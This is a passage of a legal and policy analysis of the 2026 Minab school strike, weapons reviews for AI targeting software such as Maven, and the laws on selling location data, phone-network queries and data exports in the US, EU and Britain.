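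AI can also add to the checks an army has to make. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts hope software will automatically compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a human. Once such a check takes seconds, it is clearly feasible, and an army has little excuse for skipping it.

### The strike on the school in Minab

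On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers (Yeung 2026, *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*). A preliminary American inquiry found that US forces were probably responsible. The strike is relevant here because American intelligence maps did not show that part of a military base had long ago become a school, according to a preliminary assessment that Klare cites. There is no known link between the strike and bought or intercepted phone data.

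*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises further details that Bloomberg later obtained from officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. Walls and separate entrances appear to have cut the school off from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. Sgourdou (2026), writing for HuffPost Greece, relays a CNN report that military personnel had ignored warnings about old data.

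A UN fact-finding mission reported in September 2026 that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. It rejected the idea that a missile aimed at the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound had gone astray. This finding is compatible with reports that the military hit the school by accident, if the military mistakenly believed that the building still belonged to the base.

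The mission also said that the United States had failed to adequately verify the intelligence it relied on, which placed a senior Iranian commander at the site, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. That resembles the invented case, but neither AP nor The Jerusalem Post reports whether the intelligence came from an informant, an intercept or something else, so the accurate entry is again "unknown".

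The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. In its view, American forces knew of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object and acted recklessly. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. Rona (2026) writes in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

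One difficulty is that a missile aimed at a single building is not indiscriminate in the ordinary sense. It is also unclear whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, but the International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge.

A breach of the duty to verify does not depend on either point. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The presumption of civilian use in Article 52(3) also applied to the school. Orenstein's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) discusses this presumption.

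The published evidence supports Human Rights Watch's conclusion. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that public information showed a school at the site and satellite images showed the new walls and entrance. Staff would have reviewed the target in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but without comparing current images with older ones, they would have had little reason to doubt it. This may excuse the individual reviewers, but it does not explain why the military had not given them an up-to-date file on a fixed site that had been in its databases for years.

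Accounts differ on whether AI contributed to the error. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. By September, according to Erfan's summary, Bloomberg's sources said overreliance on AI had contributed, and some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag the inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target. Both accounts can be right if people made the original mistake and then relied on Maven to catch it.

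The Pentagon had also removed some of the people who might have caught the error. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration ended a programme, launched in 2022, that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. Central Command's civilian harm team shrank from ten people to one, according to Erfan, and no civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

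By early July, the military had not ordered the broader intelligence review that normally follows a noteworthy strike, KEYT reported. Investigators in a separate inquiry had interviewed service members involved, but the Pentagon had not published the inquiry's findings when the UN mission reported in September.

### Does targeting software need a weapons review?

If staff expected Maven to detect outdated intelligence, someone should have tested whether it could. Article 36 requires a legal review of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", but lawyers disagree about whether this covers software that only provides recommendations.

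The argument against reviewing decision-support systems as weapons is that they injure nobody by themselves. If everything that informed an attack needed a review, maps and radios would need one too. Human Rights Watch, which is highly critical of Israel's targeting tools, says they are not weapons, although the laws of war restrict how armies use them.

Supporters of reviews reply that a "method of warfare" can include how an army chooses its targets. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska argues that the duty to conduct reviews extends to AI decision-support systems even though they cause harm only indirectly. This is the more persuasive view for software that proposes or ranks targets, because such software influences who is attacked in a way that a map does not.

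A review would judge how the system is expected to be used, so it could not approve any particular strike in advance. It could establish how often the system proposes civilian homes as targets, whether it displays the age and source of each record, and whether users can see the reasons for a ranking. Adding a broker's data could change these findings, because a system that works well with live drone footage may be much less reliable with phone records that are days old. The army would therefore need to review the system again after adding the data.

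The United States reviews weapons under its own policies. According to the Brennan Center, a Pentagon directive requires senior officials to review weapons that can identify and fire on targets without human involvement. Maven leaves the decision to a person, so it probably falls outside that requirement. The Brennan Center also reports that the Pentagon has halved the staff of the office that oversees much of its operational testing. A government that rejects Article 36 reviews for software still has a reason to test it, because commanders can't judge how far to rely on a system without knowing its error rate.

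### When a data supplier takes part in the fighting

Under Article 51(3), civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Someone who supplies location data for an attack could therefore become a lawful target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, published guidance on this in 2009. It sets three conditions, all of which an act must meet:

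1. The act is likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects protected from attack.
2. It causes that harm in a single step, or is an integral part of a specific military operation that does.
3. Its purpose is to support one side in the conflict against the other.

The guidance does not deal with data brokers, but its conditions would probably give these results:

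| Act | Direct part in hostilities? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A broker sells a worldwide file to many customers, including an army | No | The army still has to find a target in the file and attack it |
| An engineer maintains an army's search tool | Usually no | The work supports the army in general, not a specific attack |
| A telecom employee answers a location query without knowing its purpose | No | The employee is unaware of any part in the fighting |
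| A telecom employee locates a commander's phone for a strike that is under way | Yes | The location is tactical intelligence for a specific attack |

The same reasoning applies to the Revolutionary Guard's appeal to people in the Gulf to report where American troops had gone. A resident who passed on an address for use in a planned attack could lose civilian protection while doing so.

Under the guidance, the telecom employee in the last row regains protection once the act is over. Bill Boothby, a former legal officer in Britain's Royal Air Force, has criticised this time limit because it lets a civilian move in and out of the fighting. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of military law, considers the requirement of a single causal step too narrow. He would treat unclear cases as participation, arguing that this gives civilians a reason to stay away from the fighting. The Pentagon's manual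 also rejects significant parts of the guidance.

Schmitt's argument is reasonable for an analyst who picks out phones for strikes. It works badly for bulk sales, because an advertising engineer may not know that an army is at the end of the chain of resellers, and so can't choose to stay out of the fighting.

Under Article 52, a company's telephone exchange can become a military objective if an army uses it to find targets and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage. The attacker would still have to count the civilian employees inside when weighing the expected harm.

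### Troops in hotels

Defenders also have duties towards civilians. Boothby (2026) says in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* that Iran should not place a school near a military compound. Amnesty International (2026) called on the Iranian authorities to move civilians away from military objectives where feasible. Iran's failure to do so would not have made the school a lawful target, because one side's breach does not release the other from its duties towards civilians.

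Article 58 also applies to the American troops' move into hotels after Iran damaged their bases. It does not ban such a move outright, because it requires only feasible precautions, and leaving soldiers on a base under bombardment could have killed many of them. But the military would have had to consider alternatives, such as taking over a whole hotel or choosing one outside the city centre. It is not publicly known whether these were available. Placing soldiers among guests to deter an attack would violate the separate ban on human shields in Article 51(7), but the reported reason for the move, damage to the bases, does not suggest that intention.

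Housing troops can make a hotel a military objective, but an attacker still has to verify that the troops are there and weigh the harm to guests and staff. Bought data showing phones from an American base at the hotel would not be enough to do either, because some of the phones may belong to diplomats or contractors, who are generally civilians, and the data will not include many guests' phones.

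Article 58 also requires "other necessary precautions" to protect civilians from military operations. If an army has to house soldiers in a hotel, these could include keeping the soldiers' traceable phones out of the building.

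## Rules on selling location data and access to telephone networks

An army can stop soldiers from taking phones into a hotel, but it cannot recall location records that brokers have already sold. Other rules apply earlier, to the companies that collect location data, sell it, send it abroad or give outsiders access to telephone networks. Most of these rules exist to protect consumers, but two American measures, both less than three years old, are meant to keep the data from hostile states.

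### The FTC's orders against three brokers

The United States has no general privacy law for data brokers, so the FTC relies on a broad ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Data Broker Issue Brief* (2026) still counts this ban as a way to act against brokers. The FTC's order against X-Mode became final in April 2024, and its orders against Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics became final in January 2025.

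All three orders restrict the sale of records from sensitive places such as clinics, places of worship and shelters. The later Mobilewalla and Gravy orders include military sites among these places, but the X-Mode order does not name them. Mobilewalla may no longer collect data from advertising auctions except to take part in them. Gravy's order exempts some national security and law enforcement work, so Gravy's subsidiary Venntel did not have to stop supplying the government altogether.

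These orders bind only the companies they name, so a hostile state that Mobilewalla turned away could try another broker. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, and can seek penalties only if the company later violates its order.

Removing military sites from a file also hides less than it seems to. The broker can remove only the sites it has on a list, and a secret outpost like the cement factory in Syria would not be on it. Even after a known base is removed, the file may still show hundreds of phones disappearing at the same gate every morning, reappearing in the evening and returning to their owners' homes.

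### California's deletion system

Californians can now use a single request to ask every registered broker to delete their data. Since 1 August 2026, brokers have had to process these requests every 45 days, according to *DROP Update*, a presentation on the system. Bloomberg Law's *Data Brokers and Their Practices Unmasked* (2026) reports that the state's register listed over 500 brokers in March, and that about 110 admitted to collecting precise locations. California has started to penalise brokers that fail to register. One, LocateSmarter, has to pay $116,490, according to Rutan & Tucker's *California Data Broker Developments*.

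Brokers also have to tell the state whether they sell data to, or share it with, "foreign actors", meaning the governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea or companies based there. For 2025, 33 brokers said they did. EPIC's *The Data Brokers Selling US Data to Foreign Actors, According to California* (2026) published their names, and within two days seven of them said their entries were wrong. The other 26 entries are worth investigating, but they do not show that any location data reached a foreign army. Brokers will face audits every three years from 2028, and EPIC wants the auditors to check brokers' answers independently.

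Deletion requests help the person who makes them, but they are a poor defence for a military unit. They cover only Californians who ask, and a buyer looking for a unit does not need any particular soldier's phone. Rounds of deletion are also 45 days apart, which is longer than the 38 days of heavy fighting in the Iran war.

### Why German location data was still for sale

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation is much stricter on paper. A company needs a legal basis to handle someone's location data, which in advertising usually means consent, and it may not reuse the data for an incompatible purpose. The regulation also covers companies outside the EU that monitor people inside it, and fines can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. Datastream, a broker in Florida, nevertheless offered the movements of millions of phones in Germany to any paying customer through a marketplace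 in Berlin, and it is hard to see how this could have been lawful.

The main failure seems to have been enforcement. Each company in the chain can cite its supplier's assurance that users agreed, and regulators first have to find out who collected the data, which is still unknown in Datastream's case. A German regulator could fine a company in Florida but would have trouble collecting. The marketplace can argue that it only introduces buyers to sellers and never handles the records. Sherman includes European countries among those that have failed to regulate brokers strongly.

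### Two American bans on exports

The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024 was the first federal law aimed at sales of Americans' data to foreign adversaries. *Closing the Front Door* (Licata, 2026) summarises the Act. The Justice Department's rule followed on 8 April 2025, and the department gave companies until 8 July to comply before full enforcement. The rule's text is in eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025).

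| | 2024 act | Justice Department rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | Brokers that sell data they did not collect themselves | All US companies, citizens and residents |
| Forbidden customers | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and entities they control | Those four, Cuba and Venezuela; companies based there or at least half owned from there; people who work for them or mainly live there |
| Amount of location data | Any | Data on more than 1,000 US devices within 12 months; any amount from 736 listed areas, or if the seller markets it as data on government or military personnel |
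| Enforced by | FTC | Justice Department |
| Penalties | Civil penalties for each violation | Up to $368,136 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater; for wilful violations, up to $1 million and 20 years in prison |

The Justice Department's rule defines location data as precise if it is accurate to within 1,000 metres. The rule applies even if the seller has removed names or encrypted the data. An American citizen's phone counts towards the rule's 1,000-device threshold wherever it is, so the rule covers American soldiers' phones in Iraq.

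The rule also treats an advertising auction as a sale of data. In one of its examples, an American ad exchange illegally passes the advertising IDs and internet addresses of more than 100,000 US users to advertisers in a forbidden country. If the data includes precise locations, the limit is 1,000 devices. An app developer can also break the rule by knowingly including an SDK that sends such data to a company in one of these countries.

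The list of 736 areas has received the most criticism. In a letter published by Senator Ron Wyden's office (2026), three members of Congress point out that it omits the White House, Congress, CIA headquarters and the laboratories that design nuclear weapons. One protected zone in Washington ends a block from the Capitol. The lawmakers want the department to designate the whole capital region, which would also protect secret offices without revealing their addresses.

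These omissions matter less for large files, because the rule covers data on more than 1,000 American phones wherever the phones were. The list matters for small, targeted sales, and it has a bigger gap for troops abroad. The law firm Mayer Brown used AI to identify the listed sites, and its *DOJ Data Security Program* (2025) places them in the 50 states, Washington, D.C., Puerto Rico and Guam. The list therefore appears to leave out every base in Germany and the Gulf.

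Suppose a broker sells a file on 300 phones seen at a hotel in Erbil. The Justice Department's rule does not forbid the sale, even to a buyer in one of the six countries, unless the broker markets the file as data on government or military personnel. The 2024 act has no minimum number of phones, but it protects people who reside in the United States, and it is unclear whether that includes soldiers stationed abroad. Sanctions would probably make a direct sale to Iran illegal anyway, so an Iranian buyer would have good reason to hide its identity.

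### A front company and a foreign broker

Iranian intelligence could set up a marketing company in Singapore and order a year of location data from a broker in Florida. Both measures forbid the sale if Iran controls the company. The Justice Department's rule counts indirect ownership and bans deals meant to evade the rule, and one of its examples involves a front company. But the broker breaks the rule only if it knew, or reasonably should have known, who the buyer was. If the owner on paper is Singaporean, the broker may not notice that Iran controls the company.

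The broker must still make any foreign buyer promise not to resell the data to the six countries, and must report a suspected breach within 14 days of learning about it. The May letter calls resale through countries with weak privacy laws a "huge loophole" but does not mention this required promise. The promise narrows the loophole for honest resellers but does little to stop a buyer who lies, such as a company set up to supply Iran. Before either measure existed, American brokers sold lists of service members to the Duke researchers, who used a .asia address, with little or no checking. The rule gives brokers a reason to check more carefully, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test.

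A company outside the United States could collect the data itself, from auctions for ads on phones in Iraq, and sell it to Iran. The rule binds US persons, so it would apply to this company only if the company caused an American to break it. An American exchange that supplied the data should have obtained the promise about resale. If the app, the exchange and the collector are all foreign, neither American measure is likely to apply. The EU's regulation would cover a collector based in Europe, but a European authority would first have to find the collector.

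Neither measure covers the phones of foreigners outside the United States. An enemy could learn a lot about an American base from the phone location data of its Iraqi drivers and cooks, but an American broker may sell that data without counting it towards the threshold.

Enforcement has been weak so far. Licata, who helped run the programme at the Justice Department, writes that it has "largely remained inert" since April 2025. In August 2026 he was still urging the department to bring its first civil cases. The administration requested no money for the programme in its 2027 budget, although the department had estimated that it needed about $15 million a year. Licata has an interest in the programme because he helped build it, but a lack of cases is easy to verify.

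Even the maximum civil penalty of $368,136 may not deter every seller. Datastream's subscription cost about $14,000 a month, so one such customer would bring in that much in roughly 26 months. A prison sentence is a stronger deterrent, but prosecutors would have to prove that the seller acted wilfully.

Private lawsuits might fill part of the gap. In September 2025, plaintiffs sued the advertising companies Index Exchange and Xandr under a federal wiretapping law, alleging that the companies had passed on users' data in violation of the rule. Best Law Firms calls these the first known lawsuits of this kind.

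### Who may send queries over the phone network

Rules on selling data do little against signalling queries, because an operator that answers one sells nothing and usually thinks it is helping to connect a call. The Justice Department's rule bars American operators from selling their customers' locations to buyers in six countries, including Iran, but it exempts the network data they exchange with operators there so that travellers' phones work.

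Britain has gone furthest in restricting who can send these queries. Its ban on leasing global titles covers operators that hold British numbers and is based on Ofcom's power over those numbers. According to Ofcom, new leases have been illegal since April 2025 and existing ones since 22 April 2026, with exceptions for two uses. Before the ban, the GSMA's voluntary code had failed to stop malicious messages.

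A tracker can still get access without a lease. Ofcom's *Guidance for number range holders to prevent misuse of Global Titles* notes that malicious messages have also come from addresses that operators had not leased out, possibly because a customer was using a service that ran on them. The ban would also be hard to enforce in the Channel Islands, where Sure was still leasing out signalling services on the day the ban took effect for existing leases.

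A tracker who loses a British address can also rent one in another country. The groups that Citizen Lab followed were already using addresses from Sweden, Cambodia and Uganda. Iran does not need to rent addresses, because its own operators have roaming agreements across the Gulf.

In 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) opened an inquiry into the weaknesses of SS7 and Diameter, CyberScoop reports. No binding rule appears to have followed. A rule could require American operators to reject suspicious queries about their customers, but a soldier roaming in Bahrain also depends on the Bahraini network. A Bahraini government spokesperson told the Financial Times that operators there are required to have firewalls. The queries blocked in February and March suggest that some firewalls in the region worked, at least against the attempts they detected.

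### The Supreme Court ruling on carrier fines

American carriers used to provide their customers' locations to companies known as aggregators, which sold the data to businesses offering location services. The FCC investigated after news reports revealed abuses in 2018. John Bergmayer of the consumer group Public Knowledge said that bounty hunters and "even a rogue sheriff" had used the data to track people (quoted in Bode, Cushing and Masnick, *Location data stories*).

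In 2024 the FCC fined T-Mobile roughly $80 million, AT&T $57 million, Verizon $47 million and Sprint $12 million for failing to protect customers' location data. The carriers paid and then challenged the fines in court, arguing that they had a right to a jury trial first. One appeals court agreed with AT&T, and two ruled against the other carriers.

On 4 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled eight to one for the FCC. Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the FCC's procedure is constitutional because its fines are not binding by themselves. If a company refuses to pay, the Justice Department has five years to sue and must prove the case to a jury from the beginning. Until the department wins, the company owes no interest, and the FCC may not hold the unpaid fine against it.

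The ruling therefore keeps the FCC's power to punish carriers that sell locations, but it also makes clear that they can ignore a fine until the Justice Department sues. If more of them do so, enforcement will depend on whether the department has the staff and the will to go to court. The fines concern what American carriers do with their own customers' data, so they do not affect a foreign operator that requests a phone's location.

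### Export controls on surveillance vendors

Governments can also control the companies that sell tracking tools. Israel's defence ministry oversees Rayzone's sales. In the EU, exporters need a licence for listed surveillance products, and sometimes for unlisted ones that a buyer might use for repression. In 2021, the United States put the Israeli spyware makers NSO Group and Candiru on a trade blacklist, which restricts what American suppliers may sell to them but does not forbid the two companies from selling their own products to others.

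The effect of these controls depends heavily on where a vendor does business. European licensing may not apply to software that First Wap supplies from Jakarta, even though Europeans run the company. A government that grants a licence has approved the customer but does not necessarily supervise each search. The controls probably have little effect on Iran, which has its own operators and hackers and would be unlikely to get a licence from any of these governments.

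### Proposals in Congress

The latest defence authorisation act to become law, for fiscal year 2026, contains a statement of concern about commercial spyware. The statement is not binding, according to Legis1.

Jan Schakowsky, a Democratic congresswoman from Illinois, submitted a stronger provision for the 2027 bill. Her amendment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would stop brokers from knowingly selling to anyone information about troops, veterans or their families, including their precise locations and patterns of life. It would also ban the sale of lists of such people to hostile countries. The amendment does not appear to have become law.

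The amendment's enforcement section is flawed because it would let the secretary of defence go to court only if a violation had made someone's information public. Read literally, that would exclude the most dangerous case, in which a broker sells the data to a foreign intelligence service that keeps it secret. A company that later defied a court order would owe the person concerned legal costs and actual damages, but the damages would be hard to prove.

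Representative Harrigan wants to stop technology companies from selling what he calls the "digitalised footprint" of US government employees. To comply, companies would have to know which phones belong to government employees, and a complete list of those phones would be valuable to foreign spies. Schakowsky's amendment needs no such list because it covers only knowing sales, but a broker could sell an unlabelled file and claim not to know that it included soldiers.

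The *Health and Location Data Protection Act of 2026*, which Senator Elizabeth Warren and three colleagues introduced in the U.S. Senate in July 2026, would prohibit brokers from selling location data. Because the ban would cover everyone, a broker would not have to work out who owned a phone or who was behind a buyer. Foreign brokers could still sell data they had collected themselves, and the bill does not appear to have passed either chamber.

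### The advertising industry's objections

Advertising and data companies have opposed many of these rules. When California was debating its deletion law in 2023, their trade groups argued that mass deletion would weaken fraud checks and give large platforms an advantage over small companies. The point about platforms has some merit, because laws aimed at brokers often exempt companies that collected the data from their own users, as the 2024 act does, and the largest platforms have the most users. The fraud argument is a weaker defence of selling location files. A bank may want to check whether a customer is near the shop where someone is using his card, but that does not require the overnight locations of ten million phones.

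Companies also complain about the cost and complexity of the Justice Department's rule, whose published text is more than 700 pages long. Licata partly agrees. He writes that many firms want to comply but do not know how, and that they are spending heavily on audits while they wait for licences and advice from the department.

Mobilewalla's record shows that contracts forbidding bidders to keep auction data for other purposes achieve little when nobody checks. Ad exchanges can argue that they already impose this ban and that regulators should pursue the companies that break it, but leaving precise coordinates out of the auction is a more direct solution. App developers would lose some income. However, Google says it already withholds these coordinates, which suggests that free apps can survive without telling every bidder which building someone is in.

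### The government as customer and regulator

The US government buys location data and also decides who else may buy it. If it stopped the trade, its own agencies would lose a source of data. The Justice Department's rule exempts the government's official business, including work by its contractors, and the order against Gravy has an exception for national security. An export ban suits the government because it is meant to cut off adversaries without reducing American agencies' supply.

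No public document shows that officials protected the trade for this reason. But Sherman argues that when governments leave gaps in privacy law for the sake of national security, those gaps can become threats themselves. Under an export ban the files still exist, so a front company can buy them or a hacker can steal them, as one did from Gravy.

The best argument for keeping the trade is that a ban on American brokers would hurt only the American side. Foreign brokers would keep selling, so Iran could still buy data on American soldiers while the Pentagon lost some of its data on Iranian ones. This is a serious objection to a law that covers only brokers, but a much weaker one to limits on collection, because Apple and Google, both American companies, make the software on nearly all the world's smartphones. Apple's tracking prompt reduced the supply of location data to brokers wherever they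 were based. A similar change on Android would deprive American agencies of some data too, but they also have satellites and a worldwide interception system, and Iran has far fewer alternatives.
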